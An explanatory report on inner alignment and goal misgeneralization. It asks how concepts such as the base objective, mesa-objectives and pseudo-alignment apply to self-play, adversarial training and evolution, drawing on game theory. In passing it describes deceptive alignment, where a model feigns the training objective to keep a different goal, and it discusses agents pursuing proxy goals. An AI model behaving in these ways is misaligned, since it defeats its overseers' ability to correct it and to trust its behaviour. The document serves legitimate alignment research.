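# Inner alignment when training has no fixed base objective: self-play and adversarial training

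## What are inner alignment and goal misgeneralization, and why do both need a base objective?

Inner alignment and goal misgeneralization are concepts from AI safety research. Both concern a possible gap between the objective developers train a system on and the objective the trained system pursues. For example, a program that developers reward for collecting coins may instead learn to run to the right. Inner alignment concerns an objective represented inside the system, whereas goal misgeneralization concerns the system's behaviour in situations that training did not contain. To apply either concept, we need to know what the training objective was. This is easy enough when a developer writes one reward function and never changes it. It is harder when a system trains against opponents that are also learning, as many game-playing programs do, because its score then depends on which opponent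 it meets.

### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Developers train a machine-learning model by choosing an objective function, which assigns a number to how well the model performs, and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to improve that number. Training therefore selects, from all the models a given network could become, one that scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* and the criterion it uses to select among possible models the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, the base objective is generally the expected return, the total reward the agent can expect to collect.

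A trained model may or may not itself be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. This definition depends on how the system works, so its results alone cannot show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search. Most image classifiers do not search either. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and then picks the plan with the best predicted outcome is an optimizer, and if training produced it, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). The objective it uses in its search is its *mesa-objective*. This is whatever objective the base optimizer happened to find that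 led to good performance in training, and no programmer writes it down.

A third kind of objective, the *behavioural objective*, is the one that a system's behaviour appears to pursue, and it can be identified without looking inside the system. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Any object trivially has one, since even a bottle cap can be described as succeeding at behaving like a bottle cap. The concept becomes informative when behaviour pushes coherently in one direction. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. It plainly behaved as if it were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics and had no very coherent mesa-objective. This was speculation, since nobody had mapped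 the system's internals.

Why would training produce a mesa-optimizer at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in N different instances, each of which calls for its own policy, and suppose the base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Producing a model that can itself apply x bits while it runs costs f(x) of these. The rest goes into tuning the model in advance and has to stretch over all N instances, so that each instance receives

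(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards nothing and the second does not, so it pays to spend the effort on a model that searches. The assumptions are crude, as the paper admits. Its illustrations are Go, chess and shogi, where board positions are too various for tuned heuristics to suffice and where the best programs of the time ran a hand-written tree search guided by a learned network. A plain network that played chess well, on this argument, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search by itself.

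### Pseudo-alignment and the formula for training

If training produces a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective may differ from the base objective without any sign of this in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective gives 1 for reaching anything red, and in these mazes the two always agree. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue door, it is *robustly aligned*. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it is *pseudo-aligned*. Its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective on past data but does not agree in general. If it wanders without reliably reaching either, it has lost its skill, and we learn little about its objective.

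Pseudo-alignment comes in several forms. The most important is proxy alignment, in which the model pursues something that correlated with the base objective during training. A cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. A robot may also clean well because of a mistake, if it aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which the model represents the base objective and temporarily acts on it so that training will not alter its own, different objective.

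Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. In the second equation, the parameters determine a mesa-objective, O_mesa, and the model follows the policy that is best by that objective. This is a simplification, since real models search imperfectly. In the first equation, training picks the parameters whose policy has the highest expected score on the base objective. O_mesa affects this score only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour throughout training get the same score, and training cannot use the score to choose between them.

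The equations also assume that O_base is a fixed function of the model's policy alone, an assumption the paper has no need to defend. The expectation averages over chance events in the training environment, but it doesn't depend on how far training has progressed or on what any other model is doing, so the same policy gets the same expected score at the start of training and at the end. Without this assumption, "the parameters that maximize the base objective" would not refer to anything definite, because the ranking of models could change during training.

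Given a base objective, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want divides in two. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers intended. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Later writers have revised the definition of inner alignment, but this report uses the one above. The terms are named for where a mismatch occurs: an outer failure is between the machine-learning system and the people outside it, while an inner failure is within the system.

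### Goal misgeneralization

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, because there was no precise general definition of an optimizer and researchers had little ability to interpret neural networks. Goal misgeneralization avoids this difficulty by describing only behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to an agent that keeps its capabilities when conditions change but pursues a goal other than its training reward.

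Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple arcade-style game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random accessible places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The reward was specified correctly, but during training going right had always led to the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn than reaching the coin.

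The effect is more persistent in some settings than in others. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a related experiment, an agent had to find a piece of cheese that could lie anywhere within a region around one corner of a maze. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. It is also not always obvious which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two components, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the critic assigned the highest value to standing at the wall, but the actor walked straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

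An agent that runs past a coin has to be told apart from one that merely flounders, and for this Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. One explanation treats the policy as an "agent" that acts to achieve some reward function R, and the other treats it as a "device" d that maps observations to actions without any goal. Averaging over all candidate reward functions and all candidate devices, each weighted by its prior probability η, gives two likelihoods:

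p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a small grid world, using trajectories they constructed to imitate each kind of outcome. Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

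| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the training situation | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Loss of capability | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Success in new situations | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The criterion correctly separates the floundering policy from the other three, but these are simple, artificial cases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that for large environments the computation becomes intractable and a sensible prior over objectives is hard to define. They also note that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

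In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, and Langosco and colleagues took the term from them. The definition starts with a scoring function s that training uses to select a model. It also requires that, in the new situation, the model can still do what the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The capability requirement matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with learned models of how the world changes and of reward. Improving the world model will usually make the policy more competent, but if the reward model is biased, this can make things worse because the policy plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

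Goal misgeneralization and inner alignment failure overlap but are not the same. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective can cause goal misgeneralization, but so can a set of heuristics that always leads the agent to the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Recent writing distinguishes the two. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, treats them as separate ways a system may acquire a goal its designers did not want.

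### What the base objective does in these definitions

One function of the base objective is to select the model, as in the equation for θ*, and the notion of a proxy depends on this function. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended reward on the training distribution but diverges from it elsewhere. "Go right" was a proxy for "reach the coin" because training had favoured models that reached the coin. Without a definite answer to what training favoured, there would be no definite answer to what the learned goal was a proxy for.

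The base objective is also the standard of comparison in new situations. No training maze had a blue door, but the function "1 for reaching a door" still assigns a score to an agent in a maze that has one. In the grid-world results above, the policy that misgeneralizes and the policy that succeeds in new situations are both classified as agents with probability 0.9999, so comparing likelihoods cannot distinguish them. The other half of the definition, low reward, does. Without the reward function, the criterion can still identify a policy as goal-directed but cannot classify its goal as wrong.

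Hubinger argued on AXRP that this standard matters even for a system that never stops learning. Each new data point is a small deployment, with everything before it as the training set, because the model has to generalize to it before any correction arrives. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by the team behind the Shah paper, gives an example. In a grid world where trees grow back slowly, an agent that kept learning came to chop trees as fast as it could and drove them extinct, although sustainable chopping would have earned more reward. The argument seems right, and it is useful for self-play, where learning is also continuous. But the reward for chopping a tree never changes in this example, so the argument shows that the definitions don't need a boundary between training and deployment, but not that they can do without a standard that stays the same throughout learning.

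Finally, the base objective is needed to distinguish outer failures from inner ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the usual distinction between goal misspecification, an outer failure in which the training objective does not capture what people wanted, and goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a different goal even if the objective is perfectly correct. The two can also occur together. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish specification gaming, which exploits a flaw the designers did not foresee in their specification, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the specification is correct. Both distinctions depend on comparing the training objective with what people wanted and with what the system pursues. Without that objective, we can still compare what people wanted with what they got, but we cannot divide the difference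 into outer and inner failures.

Even with only one learner, it can be hard to tell whether bad behavior comes from goal misgeneralization or from a flawed objective. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave advice on the best ways to rob a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization, but the objective may have been at fault, because OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, and they might well have rated such answers highly. InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed with one another. The post proposes to settle such cases by asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized; if not, it did what the scoring encouraged. The test is sensible, but it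 assumes there is a fact about what the training process would have scored in a situation that may never have arisen.

### Games, equilibria and self-play

Hubinger and colleagues include Go, chess and shogi among their main examples, and the programs they had in mind learned by playing against themselves. They also suggest that mesa-optimizers could appear in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data, such as images, and a second learns to tell it from real data, each improving in response to the other. They do not adjust the definition of the base objective for either case. A few terms from game theory help show why it might need adjusting.

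In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. A strategy's payoff in such a game depends on the opponent's strategy. A *best response* to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that does at least as well against it as any other. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper.

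A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least that much against any opponent. However, an equilibrium strategy does not necessarily exploit weak play. Against an opponent who always plays rock, random play breaks even on average, while paper wins every round.

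*Self-play* means training a player against current or past copies of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the technical account of OpenAI Five, describes a typical arrangement. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against earlier versions. The developers included the earlier versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor. Every ten iterations, they added the current agent to the pool of past opponents. Each past opponent had a quality score, which fell when the current agent beat it, and the system sampled from the pool according to these scores.

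An outsider could describe the aim of OpenAI Five's training as "win at Dota", which is how Hubinger described the system's behavioural objective. But at any given step, training raised a more specific quantity, the expected reward against a particular mixture of opponents, and that mixture kept changing as the system progressed. Hubinger also argued on AXRP that when many systems are trained separately for different tasks, each has its own inner alignment problem. One could similarly ask whether each player in a game has a mesa-objective that agrees with its base objective. But a player's score is a function O(π, π′) of its own policy π and its opponent's policy π′, whereas the base objective in the equation for θ* is a function of only one policy.

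## What stays fixed and what changes when learners are trained against each other?

When a program learns chess through self-play, the rules of the game stay the same. But the word "objective" can refer to at least four things in self-play, and only some of them stay the same during training.

### Four meanings of "the objective"

The familiar *game reward*, the rule that scores a finished game, stays fixed throughout training. But a base objective has to score models, and this rule scores only games. A model's score depends on which games it will play, and that depends on its opponent.

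The *payoff function* O(π, π′) is the expected game reward of policy π against opponent π′. We can picture it as a table with a row for every possible policy and a column for every possible opponent. Training does not change any entry in this table, so the payoff function is fixed too. But it does not rank policies, because one policy may do better than another against some opponents and worse against others.

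Choosing one opponent gives the *current objective*, a single column of the table. This does rank policies, and the learning algorithm works on it at each step, but it changes whenever the opponent changes. For OpenAI Five, which trained against a shifting mixture of opponents, it was a weighted average of many columns. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this makes the environment appear non-stationary to each agent. The same action in the same situation can lead to different results at different times.

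Lastly, "the objective" might mean a function that the two learners' joint dynamics optimize. It would depend on both learners' parameters and rise throughout training, even though neither learner trains on it. Nobody writes down such a function in advance, and it may not exist.

The equation for θ* needs a fixed function that scores a single policy. The game reward and the payoff function are fixed but do not score single policies. The current objective scores single policies but changes. Although a self-play program plays itself, a policy's payoff against itself, O(π, π), does not work as the base objective in a zero-sum game where both sides have the same options (as in chess, if the players take turns with White). Every policy breaks even against itself on average in such a game, so the best chess player in the world and the worst would both score 0.

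In self-play, the same policy can get a different score later because its opponent has learned something. This is easy to confuse with a more ordinary effect. *Diversifying AI* (2023) points out that in reinforcement learning the policy affects the objective, because its actions control which states come next. That is also true of an agent alone in a maze, where it does no harm because the expected return already takes these effects into account.

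### Transitive and cyclic games

A change of opponent does not always change the ranking of policies. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out when it does, for two-player zero-sum games in which both players have the same options. They write φ(v, w) for the performance of agent v against agent w, where each letter stands for the parameters of a player such as a neural network. For example, φ could be v's probability of winning minus one half. Because the game is zero-sum, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). Holding w fixed gives an objective for v, so a game is in effect a rule that turns every opponent into an objective. (The analysis leaves out generative adversarial networks, whose two networks do different jobs and cannot swap places.)

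A game is *transitive* in their sense if there is a rating function f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Suppose two candidates have ratings of 5 and 3. Against an opponent rated 1 they score 4 and 2, and against an opponent rated 4 they score 1 and −1. The stronger opponent lowers both scores by the same amount, so the better candidate stays ahead by 2. Training therefore pushes an agent towards a higher rating f, whichever opponents it meets. Since f scores a single policy and never changes, it can serve as the base objective in the equation for θ*. So self-play in a transitive game has a fixed base objective, even if nobody has written it down.

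If any opponent will do, why bother with self-play? Balduzzi and colleagues answer this by considering a slightly larger class of games, which they call *monotonic*. In these games performance need not equal the difference in ratings, but it always increases with it. The Elo system for rating chess players has this form:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. Against an evenly matched opponent, a small gain in rating noticeably raises the chance of winning. For an agent that already wins 99.75% of its games, the same gain has only about a hundredth of the effect, which leaves gradient descent with almost nothing to follow. Self-play avoids this because the opponent keeps up. In a monotonic game, the choice of opponent therefore affects how fast an agent learns but not what counts as an improvement.

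*Cyclic* games are the opposite case. Every agent's average score over all possible opponents is zero, so wins against some opponents always come with losses against others. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. Each row of this table is a current objective:

| Current opponent | Score for rock | Score for paper | Score for scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
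| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a self-play learner starts by always playing rock. Paper does best against rock, so training turns the learner into a paper player. Its opponent, a copy of itself, now plays paper too, so training next produces a scissors player. Rock does best against scissors, so the third step returns the learner to rock, no better than when it started, even though each step gained a full point against the current opponent. No rating f could rise at every step, because that would require f(paper) > f(rock), f(scissors) > f(paper) and f(rock) > f(scissors), which together imply f(rock) > f(rock).

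Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. To find the two parts, take each agent's rating to be its average score against all agents,

f(v) = ∫ φ(v, w) dw

and subtract the differences in rating from the actual scores. Whatever remains is cyclic. Here is a small example with three agents:

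| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Based on the ratings alone, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 2. Subtracting these expected margins from the actual scores leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1.

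The rating does not work as a base objective here, even though A beats both of the others. Against C, agent B scores 2 and A scores only 1, so a learner that trains only against C will learn to play like B. The ratings also depend on which agents we average over. If eight in ten agents played like C, with one each like A and B, then B's average would be 1.4 and A's would be 1. The theorem assumes some probability distribution over agents. In a purely transitive game, changing the distribution shifts all the ratings by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In any other game the ranking may change, and the rules of the game do not specify which distribution to use.

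Zhang and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The three agents in the table meet this definition. Transitivity in this sense is enough to guarantee one kind of progress in self-play, because an agent that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor beat, and so moves up a fixed ranking. But the guarantee holds only while each agent trains against its immediate predecessor. If its opponents also include older agents, as they did for OpenAI Five, training may favour a lower-ranked agent.

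How much this matters in practice depends on how cyclic real games are. Balduzzi and colleagues ran experiments with Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides 10 coins among three areas without seeing the other's choice. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, 5-5-0 beats 4-4-2, which beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-5-0. The last agent that self-play produced did worse than populations of agents trained against mixtures of their predecessors. This comparison favours the populations, since a single agent here is one fixed way of dividing the coins. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play did slightly better than two of the three rival methods in Blotto, but it was still the worst in a related game with continuous choices.

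Chess also has a cyclic part. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for cycles in over one billion games between human players. Cycles were most common among players rated roughly 1300 to 1700 and rarer among weaker and stronger players. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern among computer-generated strategies for Go, Hex and StarCraft. If learning programs follow the same pattern, self-play in these games comes close to having a fixed objective near the end of training but not in the middle. This is only suggestive, because a record of past games cannot show that a game is free of cycles. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems simply worse than the others may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full, just as rock would seem simply worse than paper to someone who had never seen scissors.

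### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows in more detail how a learner's own progress changes what it trains on. It consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a board position, the network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the game's result. The network's parameters θ are random at first. Training then repeats the following steps, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes:

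1. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, using p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reaches. The search yields a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than p does.
2. The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
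3. Gradient descent adjusts θ to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
4. The program plays its next games with the updated network.

The adjustment in step 3 minimizes a loss function,

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which the last term merely keeps the parameters small. Since the programmers wrote this formula once and never changed it, one could mistake it for a fixed base objective. But z and π come from games that the program itself has played, so the loss depends on two sets of parameters, the ones that gradient descent is adjusting and the ones that produced the games. In this respect it resembles the payoff function, which also has two arguments. Nor does a low loss indicate strong play. A program that played badly but predicted its own bad moves and their results accurately would have a low loss.

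*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) accordingly describes v as an estimate of the expected result under AlphaZero's current policy. In an endgame that White can win only with precise play, both sides blunder early in training, White wins about as often as it loses, and the training loss pushes v towards 0. Once the program has learned the winning method, White nearly always wins, and the training loss pushes v for the same position towards 1. The two targets also change at different rates. Each game supplies a new π for every move but only one result, and this shortage of results can slow the learning of v and, in turn, later improvements in play.

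A learner's training targets can move even when its objective is fixed. An agent learning to solve a maze, for example, may alternate between improving its policy and re-estimating how good each position is, so its estimates change as it gets better. But its expected return is a fixed function of its policy, and an exact improvement step never lowers the value of any position. In self-play, the estimated value of a position depends on how both sides play, and both sides improve. A position that used to be good for White may become bad once the program has learned Black's best defence.

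Designers partly control how often the current objective changes. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its training games with the best player from all previous iterations, so the source of its games stayed the same until a better player replaced it. AlphaZero always uses its latest parameters. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it still outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program which it had not trained against, after four hours of training. This suggests that the transitive part of chess is large, at least among the versions of AlphaZero produced during training. The result does not rule out a cyclic part, and neither do the published learning curves, because they use the Elo scale and a single Elo rating for each player cannot represent a cycle.

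### Evolution as a base optimizer

The best-known illustration of inner alignment comes from biology. Hubinger and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes through offspring or other relatives. Evolution produced human brains, which pursue their own goals, and people who decide not to have children may do very badly by that standard. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, inclusive fitness is the base objective, and humans are the mesa-optimizers. The analogy already has the feature that causes trouble in self-play, because how well an organism reproduces depends on what other organisms do, and they are evolving too.

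The hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, shows what can happen. Animals meet in pairs and compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it, while doves back down if the other animal attacks. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs 4, so each can expect (2 − 4)/2 = −1. If p is the share of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are

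hawk: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 · p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 − p

Biologists often model selection with the replicator equation, in which a type spreads at a rate that depends on how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* applies it to a version with larger groups. For pairs, it gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

In a population made up only of doves, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If a few hawks appear, they get almost 2 each, so they spread until they make up half the population, at which point hawks and doves both get 0.5. The average payoff is 1 − 2p², where p is the fraction of hawks, so it falls by half even though selection always favours the more successful type. If the population instead starts with nearly all hawks, the average rises from about −1 to 0.5. Evolution in this game therefore neither maximizes nor minimizes average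 fitness.

p − p² does rise from either starting point. Its rate of change is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)², which is never negative, and it reaches its maximum when half the animals are hawks. So the joint dynamics do optimize something, but p − p² cannot serve as a base objective of the usual kind, because it scores populations, not animals or their strategies. It equals half the chance that two randomly chosen animals are of different types, and it would be strange to call an animal misaligned for not pursuing that.

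When does evolution maximize a function of an organism's own traits? Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, give an exact answer. They write fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a rare type with traits X in an environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual, other members of its species among them, so it depends on which type is already established. Metz and colleagues prove that evolution maximizes some function ψ of the traits, whatever limits there are on the traits available, if and only if there is also a function h of the environment such that

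sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + h(E)]

A single number must capture everything about a type's traits that determines whether it can spread, another must do the same for the environment, and a higher number must always help the type spread.

One of their examples meets this condition. Birds compete for a limited number of nest sites, and only birds with a site can breed. Suppose there are 100 sites, each nesting bird produces 3 young, birds without a site die before winter, and half of the remaining birds survive the winter. The population then settles at 200 birds each spring, half of which find a site. If a type that produces 5 young takes over, the spring population rises to 300, and only a third find a site. Evolution has maximized the number of young, but the average bird just replaces itself in both cases, much as a self-play agent always breaks even against itself.

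Metz and colleagues conclude that having such a function "really is a rather special property" of a model. They suspect it turns up so often in the literature because biologists build their models in ways that produce it. In a review of this work, Rohr and Loeuille (2022) also report that when a type's success depends on how common it is, evolution mostly does not optimize characteristics of the population.

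The result is closely related to the one for self-play. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, show that under the same condition the growth rate of a rare type Y in a population of type X has the form

g(Y, X) · (ψ(Y) − ψ(X))

where g is always positive. This is Balduzzi and colleagues' formula for a transitive game, except that g can stretch or shrink the difference in ratings. It cannot reverse it. Leaving ties aside, the condition fails if two types can each invade the other, if neither of two types can invade the other, or if there is a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Hawk-dove fails because of mutual invasion. A lone hawk gets 2 among doves that get 1, and a lone dove gets 0 among hawks that get −1. Neither kind of failure between two types can occur in the symmetric zero-sum games that Balduzzi and colleagues study, because if one agent beats another, the second must lose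 to the first. Only cycles of three or more agents can prevent a ranking there. Metz and Geritz consider the full condition exceedingly rare in realistic models, so they also examine how far its consequences carry over to models that nearly satisfy it.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues concede that evolution is more complicated than they make it sound and that their analogy would not stand up to "intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with different goals.

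A defender of the analogy could reply that average fitness was never the right quantity, and that inclusive fitness does better. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the view that natural selection leads organisms to appear as if designed to maximize it. They define the inclusive fitness of an individual, the "actor", as

W = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

Here w̄ is the population's average reproductive success, and Δz is how far the actor's behaviour departs from the population average. β₀ is the effect of this departure on the actor's own reproduction, β₁ is its effect on a social partner's reproduction, and r measures how closely the two are related. If helping reduces the actor's reproduction by c and increases a relative's by b, selection favours more help when br > c (Hamilton's rule).

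The hawk-dove game is no counterexample to this view. Among unrelated doves, an animal that becomes more aggressive raises its own inclusive fitness, even though the population ends up worse off. But β₀ and β₁ may depend on how the rest of the population behaves. Wild and West treat that behaviour as static for the purpose of the calculation, because a few individuals cannot change it. They give the example of offspring that either stay and compete with their relatives or leave, at some risk of dying on the way. Whether a greater tendency to leave raises inclusive fitness depends on the sign of

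−μ + r(1 − z)/(1 − μz)

where μ is the risk of dying and z is the share of offspring that leave. Take μ = 0.5 and r = 0.8. If nobody else leaves, the expression equals 0.3, so leaving pays. If 80% leave, it is about −0.23, so staying pays. (In the full model r changes with z as well.) The method for calculating inclusive fitness is the same in both populations, but the ranking of the two behaviours is reversed.

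Other defenders of inclusive fitness accept this dependence. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* endorses the view that maximization here means the success of a rare mutant against an established type, and that the fitness function must therefore depend on the established strategy as well as the individual's own. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that inclusive-fitness maximization is hard to prove in a fully general model, but defend it as a practical framework. Biologists still disagree about the right quantity. Fromhage and colleagues, whom Wild and West are answering, would add the help and harm an individual receives from its social partners, which would make the quantity depend even more directly on other organisms.

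Inclusive fitness therefore gives evolution a fixed payoff function and, in any given population, a current objective, but not a single ranking of strategies that holds in every population. The example of people who choose to have no children still works in almost any population, because someone who has no children and does nothing for relatives will have low inclusive fitness, just as a chess player who resigns on the first move will lose to every opponent. But for a trait such as readiness to fight, whether an animal has too much or too little by evolution's standard depends on how the other animals behave.

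## Does the joint training process optimize any function at all?

In the hawk-dove game, selection steadily raises p − p², a function of the whole population that no animal pursues. Training two programs against each other might likewise optimize some function of both, even though each program's objective keeps changing. Whether it does depends on the game, the learning rule, and what we require of the function.

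### Differentiable games and their potentials

Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their parameters, so we need a description of games in which players move by small steps. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, provide one. In a *differentiable game*, each player i controls some parameters wᵢ and tries to minimize a loss ℓᵢ, a smooth function that may depend on everyone's parameters. (In a two-player zero-sum game with payoff O, the first player's loss is −O and the second player's is O.) Each player works out the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. Listing these gradients one after another gives the *simultaneous gradient*:

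ξ(w) = (∇_w₁ ℓ₁, …, ∇_wₙ ℓₙ)

In the idealized version with infinitely small steps, the joint dynamics follow −ξ. With a single player, this is ordinary gradient descent. With several players, each part of ξ comes from a different loss, so ξ need not be the gradient of any single function. If ξ = ∇φ for some function φ, the game is a *potential game* with potential φ, and all the players descend the same function.

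We can test for a potential without having to guess it. If ξ = ∇φ, the rate at which one entry of ξ changes with another parameter is a second derivative of φ, and the order of differentiation makes no difference. The matrix J of all these rates, called the game's Jacobian, must therefore be symmetric. If the parameters can take any values, symmetry is also sufficient. For two players with one parameter each, x and y, the test is a single equation:

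∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y = ∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y

Joint training follows the gradient of a single function, called a potential, only if ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y = ∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y. In a zero-sum game ℓ₂ = −ℓ₁, so both derivatives must be zero, and each loss must be a function of x alone plus a function of y alone. The opponent's choice can then raise or lower a player's loss but can't change which direction reduces it. Letcher and colleagues give the example ℓ₁ = x² + y² and ℓ₂ = −(x² + y²), which has the potential x² − y². The second player keeps lowering its loss by moving y towards infinity, so having a potential does not guarantee that training converges.

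When both sides have the same options, the only zero-sum payoffs that separate in this way have the form f(v) − f(w). This is the formula for a transitive game, in which both players raise the sum of their ratings, f(v) + f(w). So self-play in these games has a potential exactly when there is a fixed rating of this kind. Economists also use a looser definition of a potential, in which each player's loss may have its own positive weight. This does not help in zero-sum games, because the two losses still have opposite signs after weighting.

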